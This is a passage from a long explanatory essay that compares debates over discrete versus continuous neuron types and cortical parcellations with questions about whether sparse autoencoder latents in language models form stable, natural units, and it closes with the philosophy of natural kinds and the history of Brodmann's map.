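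This is strong evidence that anatomy and function often divide the cortex in different places. It does not show that the combined maps are wrong, because the test scores only how well a map matches functional borders, and a map that also follows anatomy has to match them less closely. *Structure–function relationships across scales* (Constable, 2026) likewise argues that combining kinds of information does not necessarily produce better regions.

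The mismatch can be large for a single person. In each participant, *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* compared the regions that responded to moving images with the corresponding areas in the Connectome map. The median Dice overlap was 43% for one region and 11% for another, called pFST. Some of this mismatch reflects differences between people rather than between measurements, because the map began as a group average.

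### Parcels that change with the task

Even a single modality can give different borders depending on what the person is doing. *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual* (Salehi et al., 2020) used functional scans of one heavily studied person to divide the brain by its connectivity in different states, such as rest or a particular task. The parcels changed substantially from state to state, and the result was replicated in two further datasets. According to Constable, the changes were systematic enough for the shapes of the parcels to predict which task the person had been doing.

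Successful prediction shows that the parcels contain information about the task, but it is weaker evidence that the brain's functional borders moved. Suppose a location's connectivity correlates at 0.51 with one parcel and at 0.49 with the neighbouring parcel. If the task lowers the first correlation by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the location changes parcel even though its connectivity has hardly changed. The same small shift across a whole region of such locations would move a border a long way every time the person performed that task.

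Critics have similarly objected that a small local change leads the algorithm to redraw the whole map, and they compare the result to the butterfly effect. Constable replies that connectivity also changes extensively inside parcels with fixed borders, and that these changes predict the task too. This is good evidence that groups of neurons work together differently in different tasks, but it does not establish how far any border moved, because fixed borders cannot move.

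Other studies found more consistency. Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015), in *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, reported that one person's areas were reproducible and agreed with activity during tasks. *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex* found that a person's parcels during a listening task matched their own parcels at rest better than they matched other people's parcels during the task. Two maps made at rest usually agreed even more closely, so the task made some difference.

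How much a task changes the boundaries found at rest may depend on the region and the task. *Parcellation of the cingulate cortex at rest and during tasks* found three clear parts at rest in the cingulate cortex, a long strip on the inner face of each hemisphere. When participants viewed emotional faces or felt pain, the clusters became blurred and intermixed. A parcel defined at rest is therefore a reasonable first guess about the same person during a task, but anyone who treats it as a fixed functional unit should check that it still acts as one unit in that task.

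### Three views of a latent

An SAE latent also has several properties that could be compared. In the notation used earlier, latent j has an activation strength z_j, and its direction d_j is one column of the decoder matrix. One can therefore look at the inputs that make z_j large, at the direction d_j that the latent adds to the reconstruction, or at what happens to the network's output when someone removes the latent. For the last, let φ be the remaining layers of the network, which turn the reconstruction ĥ into a score for each possible next token:

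Δ_j = φ(ĥ − z_j d_j) − φ(ĥ)

The nearest equivalent of the visual cortex study would be to cluster the same latents twice, once by the inputs that activate them and once by their effects, and compare the groups. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined a related question, whether a latent has the same effect wherever it is active. They selected latents linked to a concept and latents linked to a function. They used three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

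For the concept, they chose latents that could change the country the model assigns to a city without changing facts such as the city's language. For functions, they used tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern or applying a rule about invented words. They kept latents active on at least 90% of the examples, across many different prompts. This gave 4 to 78 latents per task and SAE, none of which were among those chosen for the concept.

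The function latents matter for their tasks. In one task, the model had to learn which trigger words go with which label. Removing nine function latents from the TopK SAE cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active control latents left it at about 94% on average. Removing the function latents had a larger effect than removing controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design.

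Hoang and colleagues then removed latents one at a time, in up to 64 contexts each, and measured how consistently the effects pointed the same way:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

Δ_i is the effect of removing the same latent in context i, and n is the number of contexts. C is 1 if all the effects point in the same direction. Where C was low, they looked for other patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

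Very few latents had a single consistent direction. The four function tasks yielded 239 selections, counting a latent once for each task in which it was selected. Only three of these had a consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. Most of the rest were too scattered to show any pattern or fitted none of the categories. Among the 10,632 concept latents with enough data, 25 had a consistent direction, while 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE design, had effects with some simpler structure.

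A latent can have a single role even if its effects are scattered. If a latent helps the model copy a word, removing it should lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Those effects would be nearly perpendicular, giving a C close to 0, although the latent does the same job each time. Grouping latents by the direction of their effects would therefore separate cases with the same function. Grouping by function would keep those cases together but hide large differences in how they change the output.

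The contrast between concept and function latents is less certain because Hoang and colleagues selected the two sets by different methods, which may partly explain why the sets do not overlap. The researchers also do not claim that the whole dictionary divides so neatly. The experiment does show that a clear role and a strong causal effect are not enough to predict how the output will change in a new context.

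### The text used to train an SAE

The parcels found in one person's brain can change with the task, and the latents of an SAE can likewise change with its training text even though the network stays the same. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favours those that lower the average loss most. Suppose a latent for feature A lowers the loss by 2 units whenever A occurs, and a latent for feature B lowers it by 0.5 whenever B occurs. In a corpus where A occurs once per 1,000 tokens and B once per 100, the latent for A lowers the average loss per token by 0.002 and the latent for B lowers it by 0.005. If there is room for only one, training should favour B. If A instead occurs once per 200 tokens, its latent lowers the average loss by 0.01, and training should favour A.

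The experiments with artificial data support this. When Chanin and colleagues or Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often features occurred, or occurred together, their SAEs learned different latents. Evidence from language models is more limited. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cho and colleagues, who argued that ordinary training text can partly fall outside what the model normally produces. Cho and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on the model's own text agreed better across seeds. This suggests that the choice of text affects which latents return, but we cannot infer from it how many would return if only the corpus changed, nor from the main seed comparisons, since they kept the text fixed.

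### Whether the three views are independent

The three views of a latent do not meet the condition for independence, because one SAE supplies them all. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, and the effect of removing a latent depends on both. For a small change, it is approximately

Δ_j ≈ −z_j J d_j

where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations for that input. The strength z_j comes from the SAE's encoder and the direction d_j from its decoder, so only J comes from the rest of the network. Since d_j is fixed, the variation that Hoang and colleagues found in the direction of the effects has to come from the later layers.

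Removing latents is still a useful test, because the training loss doesn't depend on the later layers. If removal changes the output, the network uses some of the information in that direction. But the test gives little reason to prefer one set of latents to another. In the earlier example, two dictionaries covered the same four-dimensional subspace with different directions. If the output is equally sensitive to every direction in that subspace, removing a latent of strength 1 changes the output by the same amount whichever dictionary it comes from, so both dictionaries pass even though they divide the subspace differently.

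In Patch-seq, a neuron's firing does not depend on which cluster its genes put it in. A closer equivalent for networks would look for units in J without using the SAE, by finding directions in activation space to which the output responds in distinct ways. It should also use different text from the SAE's training data, or word frequencies in one corpus could shape both results. The directions could then fail to match the SAE's latents, just as firing often failed to separate the fine cell types.

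## Discrete types and continuous variation

Two transcriptomic types may fire alike and have similar shapes because the algorithm cut a continuous range of gene expression in two. A discrete type has a gap around it, meaning that few or no cells have properties between those of the type and those of its neighbours. In a gradient, cells fill the whole range, so a border could go anywhere. Cells can also fall into well-separated families but vary continuously inside each one, as Scala and colleagues found in their Patch-seq recordings. Counting types makes sense only where there are gaps, and for a gradient it is more informative to report where each cell lies along it.

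### How noise hides gaps and sampling creates them

Suppose two equally common types express a gene at average levels of 0 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1 within each type. Cells at the midpoint are 27% as common as cells at either average. If the measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the measured spread within each type grows to √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and the midpoint becomes the most common measured value, even though the cells' actual expression levels still have a gap there.

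Measuring more genes can restore the dip between the two types. Averaging 16 such genes with independent noise reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.5. If the real variation within a type affects all 16 genes alike, cells at the midpoint are again only about 40% as common as cells at either type's average. Averaging does not reduce errors that affect all of a cell's genes together, such as damage during preparation.

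Sparse sampling has the opposite effect. If a researcher draws 20 cells at random from an evenly filled range, the longest empty stretch covers 17% of the range on average, more than three times the typical spacing. With 1,000 cells, it covers less than 1%. But extra cells help only if they come from the whole range. More cells from the two regions that Tasic and colleagues sampled would have made any false gap between those regions look more convincing.

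### Continuous variation among hippocampal neurons

In 2018, Kenneth Harris and colleagues asked whether discrete classes are enough to describe the inhibitory neurons of CA1, a part of the hippocampus where earlier researchers had proposed at least 23 classes. They sequenced 3,663 of these neurons and found ten major groups, which divided into 49 fine clusters. The clusters included all the known classes, although three of those turned out to be the same class. Gene expression also varied continuously within and between classes.

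Harris and colleagues fitted a model that gave each cell a single hidden number, which predicted the levels of several genes in much the same way across many types. Cells at one end of the range were metabolically active and fast-firing, and connect close to the cell bodies of their targets. Cells at the other end were slower, and connect to distant branches or to other inhibitory neurons. Because this range runs through many distinct types, blurring between two neighbouring clusters would not easily explain it.

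A cell's recent activity also changes its gene expression, so a continuous range might reflect temporary states rather than lasting differences between cells. Xie, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial profiling of the interplay between cell type- and vision-dependent transcriptomic programs*, separated the two in excitatory neurons from the upper layers of the mouse visual cortex. Depriving mice of vision altered the mix of types and produced an activity-dependent state, which involved different gene changes from those that distinguish the types. The types themselves were still best described as a continuum, so temporary states don't fully explain the continuous variation, at least in these neurons.

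### The mosaic test

The spacing of neurons in the retina is strong evidence for discrete cell types. Neurons of the same type are spaced in a regular pattern called a mosaic, while neurons of different types are placed more or less independently of one another. In *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata*, Kozlowski, Hadyniak and Kay (2024) found that in two types of mouse starburst cell, each developing cell's branches keep the bodies of other cells of its type out of its territory, a process that requires the surface protein MEGF10.

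According to the mosaic hypothesis, the same rule holds in the cortex. Francis Crick proposed a version of this idea in 1983. *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis* (Wang, Koch and Sümbül, 2024) tests it with data that record both gene expression and position for each cell in slices of mouse brain. The cells were clustered by gene expression without using their positions, so the positions offer a separate check on the clusters.

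For each cluster, they computed a standard measure of spacing. Let n(r) be the average number of other cells of the same cluster within distance r of a cell, and λ the cluster's density per unit area. Then

L(r) = √( n(r) / (πλ) )

Cells placed randomly at density λ have an average of λπr² neighbours within distance r, so L(r) equals r. A smaller value means that the cells are spaced further apart than random placement would produce. At 100 cells per square millimetre, random placement gives an average of 0.79 neighbours within 50 micrometres. If the observed average is only 0.4, L is about 36 micrometres instead of 50. Wang and colleagues compared the observed values with those from simulated patterns.

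All the inhibitory clusters they tested showed self-avoidance, as did most of the excitatory ones. When they merged clusters into supertypes or subclasses, the avoidance disappeared, as would be expected if the clusters were pure types. Suppose m equally common types are placed independently, and no cell has a neighbour of its own type within r. After merging, cells will have (m − 1)/m of the neighbours expected by chance within r, which is half for two types and 90% for ten. The disappearance also helps to rule out the possibility that cells avoid one another only because their bodies take up space, since that would affect merged groups too.

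Wang and colleagues suggest that the test could become a gold standard for the purity of a type. It would be better at finding clusters that are too coarse than too fine. If an algorithm split a true type into two arbitrary halves, the cells in each half would still avoid one another. But they would also avoid the cells in the other half, so testing pairs of clusters could reveal the mistake.

Self-avoidance also doesn't prove that there is a gap in gene expression. If more similar cells repelled each other more strongly, a narrow slice of a gradient would show avoidance and a wide slice would not, just as clusters did here and subclasses did not. Ruling this out would require showing that repulsion stops abruptly at the edge of a cluster.

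The data have other limits. A slice flattens three dimensions into two, so cells at different depths can appear to be neighbours. The software can also misjudge where one cell ends and the next begins. Mitchel, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine this problem across several tissues and platforms in *Impact and correction of segmentation errors in spatial transcriptomics*. Wang and colleagues studied only the types least affected by such errors, so "all the inhibitory clusters" refers to a selected set. Scrambled positions and labels would mostly hide avoidance, however, so they are unlikely to have produced the positive results. The Allen Institute lists the version published in *Cell Reports* in 2025 under a more cautious title, which replaces "reveals" with "evidence" for pure types.

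The rule also fails in some places outside the retina. In the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives direct input from the retina, a neuron's nearest neighbour is often of the same type, according to *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus*. The paper defines types by how neurons respond rather than by gene expression, so they may not correspond to transcriptomic types. But if each functional type combined several types with independent mosaics, its neurons would be spaced nearly randomly, not clumped. A type that lacks a mosaic may therefore still be discrete.

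### Gradients and borders in the cortex

Parcellations assume that the brain's properties change abruptly at borders. The rival view is that many properties change gradually across the cortex. If so, a position on a continuous axis describes each location better than a parcel does. In 2016, Daniel Margulies and colleagues derived such an axis from brain connectivity measured at rest. It runs from areas for sensation and movement to the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people attend to their own thoughts than to the outside world.

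Brain imaging can make a sharp border look like a gradient. Researchers often smooth functional scans to reduce noise. If they smooth a sharp step with a bell-shaped filter 6 mm wide at half its height, the central 80% of the change spreads over about 6.5 mm. Averaging scans across people has a similar effect. If everyone has a sharp border but its position varies with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the central 80% of the change covers about 13 mm in the average map. Just as clustering always gives clusters, methods for finding gradients give continuous axes even when the cortex has borders.

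Measuring gene expression in individual cells, in place in the tissue, avoids both kinds of blurring. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, mapped more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the fetal cortex between weeks 15 and 34 of pregnancy. Of the 49 subtypes in the two main groups of excitatory neurons, 22 became gradually more or less common from the front of the cortex to the back.

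The main exception was the border between V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and its neighbour V2. At week 20 the two areas look identical under the microscope, but Qian and colleagues found a sharp line between them, with different subtypes of neuron on each side. The V1 subtypes occurred only in V1, whereas the V2 subtypes were also common elsewhere.

The sharp border between subtypes is unlikely to be an artefact of clustering. Clustering could create such a border even if gene expression changed steadily across the tissue, because cutting the range at a threshold would make the labels switch at one place. But the expression of individual genes also changed quickly, mostly within 1 to 2 mm of the border, and one gene, *NPY*, switched almost completely. A second method, which measured gene expression in small spots of tissue without sorting cells into types, showed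 the same border.

The border also changed with age. In samples from week 18, the mix of subtypes differed only modestly between the two areas, but in those from weeks 20 and 21 the border was sharp. In adults, *NPY* no longer marked V1, although the two areas still contained different neurons. Qian and colleagues found no border among dividing cells or neurons still migrating to their final positions. They suggest that early chemical gradients produce the gradual variation and that nerve fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, may later sharpen the border. If so, gradients and borders can coexist because they arise by different processes.

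Qian and colleagues could not precisely locate the primary areas for touch and hearing in their samples, so the atlas does not show whether these areas have sharp borders like V1's.

Being able to tell cortical areas apart is weaker evidence that they are discrete than finding a sharp border between them. *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* covers 4.2 million cortical neurons from mice and reports that the mix of transcriptomic types in a piece of cortex strongly predicts its area. A mix that changed steadily across the cortex, without any borders, would also predict area. Removing both eyes from newborn mice shifted the mix in the visual areas, so their identity depends partly on input.

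### Gradients inside compartments

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement, show both discrete and continuous variation. *A cross-species spatial transcriptomic atlas* maps more than a million cells in each of three primates: humans, rhesus macaques and marmosets. It describes gradients of gene expression laid over discrete compartments. For instance, gene expression varies gradually in three dimensions through the striatum, the largest structure in the group, while one part of the globus pallidus has a distinct core and shell.

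A related study of the striatum emphasised divisions more. According to a Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关*, researchers analysed 1.1 million cells from 19 human donors and identified six zones with distinct molecular signatures, which they also found in macaques. Cells from different zones look alike under the microscope, and the striatum has no clear anatomical borders. The two studies are compatible if the zones differ on average but change gradually from one to the next. Showing that the zones are discrete would require finding abrupt changes between them, as Qian and colleagues did for V1 and V2. The differences between zones also faded with age, so a division that is clear in a young brain may be harder to find in an old one.

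Some gradients have a known biological basis, so they are less likely to be noise. In marmosets, *Spatial patterning of transcriptional and regulatory programs in the primate subcortex* links gradients within hippocampal subfields to graded levels of transcription factors.

### Features that need several dimensions

The question is different for neural networks because a latent's strength is already continuous. For example, a latent for temperature could fire more strongly for hotter weather. An SAE instead makes the list of directions discrete, on the assumption that each feature needs only one. Activations are also exact, so measurement noise cannot hide a gap, although the choice of text can still create one.

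In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that some features need more than one direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. In an idealised version, day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The circle's two coordinates could be treated as separate features, but they would not be independent. If the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. To test whether models use the circle, they changed the position on it while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B worked out problems such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the models' answers changed accordingly.

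If a model's activations for the days of the week occupy only seven points on the circle, the days are still discrete in the sense that there are gaps between the points. But a list of seven unrelated categories would leave out the days' order, which the model uses in its arithmetic.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and years. They call these shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, though they describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope" for networks. To test whether the model uses the shapes, they moved activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the shapes affect the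 output, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the points in between, because a network's output changes continuously along any path through its activation space.

### Covering a curve with latents

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape. In the first, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. If the shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the group S should contain no more than k latents and satisfy

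‖h − Σ_{j∈S} z_j d_j‖ ≤ ε

for every point h on the shape, where ε is the largest error allowed. Take a circle whose points are (2 + cos θ, 2 + sin θ). Two latents along the axes, with strengths 2 + cos θ and 2 + sin θ, rebuild it perfectly. Both are active at every point and neither represents a particular day, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would probably miss the circle.

They prove that an ideal encoder will capture a shape if the reconstruction is good, some group of k latents spans the right subspace, and every two latents in the dictionary have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a three-dimensional subspace, this cosine must be below 0.2. A trained encoder may do worse than an ideal one, so the theorem shows only that capture is possible.

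The second way is tiling, in which each latent covers part of the shape. Suppose a circle is centred on the origin and k latents point outwards at equal intervals, with only the nearest one active at each point. The average share of the squared length that the reconstruction misses is

½ (1 − sin(2π/k) / (2π/k))

The average error is 6.4% with seven latents and 1.7% with fourteen. If activations fill the circle evenly, turning all the latents by the same angle leaves this error unchanged, so every rotation gives an equally good dictionary. One training seed might produce a latent centred on Monday, and another might produce one centred halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

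The rotations are no longer equally good if the activations sit only at the seven days. Latents that point at the days capture the activations fully, while latents rotated by half the angle between neighboring days lose 19% of the squared length. Training should therefore tend to produce latents that point at the days. As with cells, the number of defensible ways to divide the data depends on whether the data have gaps. One could test this in a network by checking whether latents for concepts with separate values reappear across seeds more often than latents for concepts that vary smoothly.

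Bhalla and colleagues propose that tiling helps explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. This fits the evidence that unstable latents share a reproducible subspace. But many of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 responded to fragments of spelling such as "Tro", which do not obviously form a continuum. Tiling probably accounts for some unstable latents, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most.

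Tiling can also make dictionaries look more stable than they are. If the twelve months lie at equal intervals on a circle around the origin, the directions for January and February are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, a January latent in one SAE and a February latent in another could count as a match.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested which kind of representation SAEs learn on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four latents active at once. With fewer, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents became active at each point, which they call dilution. Allowing more active latents usually improves reconstruction, so an SAE chosen for its low reconstruction error may represent curved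 features less coherently.

They then trained five SAE designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the shape needed, so none of the designs achieved compact capture on average. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the diluted state.

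Individual latents responded to limited stretches of a shape, and these stretches overlapped between latents. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the hippocampus, which each fire in one part of an animal's surroundings and together indicate where it is. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some followed the decade and others became active every ten years, following the last digit. The second group might have a simpler explanation than tiling, because Llama 3.1 reads a year such as 1987 as two tokens, "198" and "7", and these latents may partly respond to the final token.

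If a feature is spread over many latents, changing one of them can move the activation off the shape. For example, if the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, adding the full Tuesday direction to the activation for Monday gives a point whose direction is halfway between the two days but which is 1.8 from the centre. The model may never have produced such an activation during training, which could be one reason steering with single latents often works poorly.

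### Finding the groups

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by treating groups of latents as the units. Engels and colleagues found the circle of days by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because latents that capture a shape together may be perpendicular, and latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. They instead grouped latents by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics:

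p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i b_i s_i )

Here s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and b_i accounts for how often it is active overall. J_ij measures how strongly latents i and j are linked once the model has accounted for all the others. Latents that capture a shape together tend to have positive links because they are active at the same time, while latents that tile it tend to have negative links because one replaces another. A strong link of either sign therefore suggests that two latents represent the same shape.

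Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures of similarity on colours, days and temperatures, using the top three latents for each. The Ising links and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three concepts most clearly, while the cosine between directions did not separate them. The test was small, with only nine latents. When applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group that seems to track the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider the approach unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

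### Latents that match curved shapes

A more direct solution is to give each latent a richer shape to begin with. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replaced the single direction of an ordinary latent with a weighted sum of squares:

z = Σ_j λ_j (v_j · h)²

The directions v_j and weights λ_j belong to one latent, and a weight can be negative. Suppose a latent has two perpendicular directions in the plane of the days circle, both with a weight of 1. Its strength at every point on the circle is then the squared radius, so one latent responds equally to all seven days. A researcher can identify the day from where the activation falls in the plane. Rotating the two directions together within the plane leaves z unchanged, which removes the arbitrary choice involved in tiling the circle with an SAE.

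A bilinear autoencoder cannot distinguish a point from its opposite. It reconstructs the products of all pairs of activations, h_a h_b, rather than the activations themselves, and reversing the sign of every activation leaves these products unchanged. If a model represented hot and cold as opposite directions, the autoencoder would treat them alike.

Dooms and colleagues found that combining several directions in one latent reduced reconstruction error in language models. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape recovered the same subspace but learned different dictionaries, so the choice of unit still depended on the design, even though each unit could describe more than one direction. Each latent is also limited to surfaces such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids, and it will describe activations this way even where they form another shape, such as the helices in Bhalla and colleagues'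 artificial data.

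## Realism, convention and pluralism about types

A gap between two groups of cells suggests that researchers discovered the two types, while a cut through a gradient suggests that they invented them. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for groupings that are real rather than arbitrary. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts the atoms of uranium-238, which have many properties in common, with the atoms of all elements whose English names begin with "b", which share little else. Khalidi also warns that the word "natural" is misleading, because the opposite of a natural kind is an arbitrary grouping, not an artificial one. So a trained neural network could contain natural kinds even though people built it.

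Realists about a classification believe that its divisions exist whether or not anyone recognises them. Conventionalists believe that people decide where the divisions fall. Pluralists accept several different divisions as equally legitimate, each for its own purpose. All three can agree that some classifications work better than others. According to Chakravartty's *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, realists and conventionalists both start from the fact that good categories support reliable predictions, but disagree about why.

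### The realist argument

The case for realism about a cell type has three steps:

1. Several properties that could have varied independently occur together in the same cells.
2. A shared cause explains this better than coincidence or the researcher's choices do.
3. The cells with that cause therefore form a real type.

Suppose a regulatory gene is active in half of all cells. Of the cells with the active gene, 90% fire fast and 90% have short axons. Of the others, only 10% fire fast and 10% have short axons. Within each group, the two properties are unrelated. Half of all cells fire fast and half have short axons, so chance alone would give both properties to 25% of cells. The actual share is

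½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

The correlation between firing and axons disappears among cells with the active gene, as expected if the gene causes both. A realist can then predict that switching the gene off will change both traits.

Inferring that a category matches a real division because it predicts successfully is a version of what philosophers call the no-miracles argument. Khalidi argues that if scientists' categories did not match real divisions, it would be a fluke that they work so well for prediction and control. Critics reply that scientists have dropped many categories that once seemed successful.

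A more serious objection for cell types is that a common cause need not divide cells into distinct groups. If the gene's activity c varies evenly from 0 to 1 across cells, and each property occurs with probability c, then the share of cells with both properties is the average of c², or 1/3. This is again more than 25%, and the gene explains the correlation, but the cells form a single gradient.

The realist can answer by adding the premise that the cause has separate states with little in between. Evidence for this premise has to come from studying the cause, not from finding that properties occur together. With the added premise, the argument covers fewer types but is much stronger where it applies.

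### The conventionalist argument

Conventionalists start from the choices that go into any classification:

1. Every division depends on what the classifier measures, how they compare the measurements and how large a difference they require.
2. Nothing in the subject selects one set of choices over the others.
3. The division therefore reflects a human decision.

Khalidi illustrates the idea with American and British butchers, who cut up a cow differently. It would be odd for either to insist that their cuts are the true ones.

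Classification clearly involves choices, so the argument depends on whether anything in the subject gives us reason to prefer some choices over others. Sometimes the data do give such a reason. Suppose six cells have expression levels of 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and an algorithm joins neighbouring cells that differ by no more than some threshold. Any threshold from 1 up to just below 8 gives the same two groups. If the levels are instead 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, a threshold below 2 gives six groups and a threshold of 2 or more gives one. No threshold gives two groups, so a researcher who wants two must decide where to divide the cells.

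A conventionalist can reply that the threshold is only one of the choices. Another gene might show a gap elsewhere, and real data often have gaps at several scales, so someone still has to decide which groups to call "types" and which to call "families" or "subtypes". This is a good argument that the rank of a type is conventional, but it does little to show that the gaps are conventional too. A realist about the groups can accept that biologists decided to use "cell type" for groups of a certain size.

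Khalidi argues that one of the human interests classifications serve is finding out what real groupings exist. Serving human interests therefore doesn't make kinds unreal, as some philosophers have inferred. Chakravartty argues that realism about kinds themselves fails, although realism about whatever makes talk of kinds objective may survive. This disagreement matters less in the laboratory than it might seem, because on both views the regulatory gene can be real and can control firing and axons.

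### The pluralist argument

A pluralist need not doubt that the divisions are real, and claims only that there are too many of them for one classification:

1. The same cells resemble one another in several real ways, such as their origin, structure and function.
2. Groupings based on these resemblances cross, so that no single classification contains them all.
3. Which resemblance matters depends on the purpose, so several classifications are legitimate.

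Khalidi distinguishes two views called pluralism. One is that the world contains a great many kinds, which is compatible with a single correct list of, say, 5,322 mouse cell types. The other is that there are several standards for what counts as a kind, and only this view threatens the idea of a single correct list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* covers a version of pluralism called "promiscuous realism", with psychiatric categories as its main example.

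A pluralist can require each grouping to predict properties that played no part in defining it. This answers the worry that pluralism allows any grouping, such as the elements whose names begin with "b". Knowing the first letter of an element's name doesn't help a chemist predict its melting point.

A better objection comes from the long debate over how to define a species. Biologists had proposed more than 20 definitions by the end of the 1990s and, by one count, 34 two decades later. As *Cell types as species* (2022) explains, Kevin de Queiroz argued that many of these definitions share one concept of a species, a lineage that evolves separately, and differ in the criteria they use to identify it. When a lineage splits, the two branches may come to look different, stop interbreeding and occupy different habitats, in any order. While these changes are under way, biologists who rely on different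 criteria disagree about whether there are one or two species, but they agree before and afterward.

The same might be true of cell types, but the case is weaker. Biologists usually agree more as lineages diverge over time, whereas mature neurons do not keep diverging until gene expression and firing divide them into the same types. If two measurements still divide the cells differently after researchers have reduced the errors in both, pluralism becomes the better explanation.

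### The dispute over Brodmann's map

Brodmann was a realist about his cortical areas and regarded each one as an organ in itself. Cécile and Oskar Vogt, for whom he worked, shared this view, and their school divided the cortex even more finely. In 1946, the psychologist Karl Lashley and his colleague George Clark attacked the whole approach. According to *Notes on Cortical Areas in Mammals* (Sereno, 1996), they each independently divided the same spider monkey brain sections into areas and got very different results. They concluded that mammals have only about ten cortical areas.

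Lashley and Clark's experiment is good evidence that the method was unreliable, at least as they used it, but weak evidence about the number of areas. Observers can disagree about how many areas there are even if there are many. Lashley and Clark's best-known line is more qualified than their conclusion. They wrote that maps of the cortex are "little more than the whim of the individual student" unless the criteria are clear and others can check them. This does not rule out a method that meets those conditions.

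The line became well known partly because Bailey and von Bonin (1951) quoted it in the preface to *The Isocortex of Man*. They had good reasons to distrust the older maps, which relied on a few brains, often in poor condition. Brodmann never described his material precisely, and one of the Vogts' pupils mentioned correcting the staining with a camel's-hair brush. Bailey and von Bonin studied a brain removed within an hour of death from a healthy young man killed in an accident.

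They found few sharp borders. Anyone could see the difference between Brodmann's areas 17 and 18, they wrote, but the difference between 18 and 19 was tenuous. In the frontal lobe, one layer of small cells is missing near the central sulcus (the groove behind the motor cortex) and steadily thickens to 0.3 mm towards the front of the brain. Earlier anatomists had divided this gradual change into several areas. The motor area had no sharp front border either, because the giant Betz cells that define it become scattered, and some lie far ahead of the rest. These cells are also smaller further down the side of the brain, so a cell that counts as giant in one place would not in another.

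Bailey and von Bonin asked what distinguishes several areas from a single area with regional differences, and complained that Constantin von Economo, who made another famous map, never said. One can always find some difference between two pieces of cortex. Bailey and von Bonin's own map showed transitional cortex in mixed colours, such as orange between yellow and pink.

They accepted the large differences as real, so it would be a mistake to call them conventionalists. They did not deny that finer distinctions were possible, only that these served any useful purpose at the time. Sereno accuses them of letting theory influence what they saw, because their summary diagram blurred even the very sharp border of area 17, the primary visual cortex. Their text, however, treats the difference between areas 17 and 18 as obvious. The wider argument turned bitter. According to the publisher's description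 of a book by Braak, one camp accused the other of painting its preparations, and the other accused it of poor eyesight.

Later anatomists, among them Axel Schleicher, Karl Zilles and Katrin Amunts, answered Lashley and Clark by computing the borders. Software measures what share of each tiny square of a stained section consists of cell bodies. It then records how this share changes from the top of the cortex to the bottom, at many points along the section, and reduces each of these profiles to ten numbers. In *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas*, for example, the software compared neighbouring blocks of 12 to 24 profiles. It uses the Mahalanobis distance D:

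D² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average profiles of the two blocks, each a list of ten numbers, and S describes how those numbers vary and correlate within blocks. A difference counts for more in a number that usually varies little. The pair of blocks moves along the cortex, and a significant peak in D marks a possible border.

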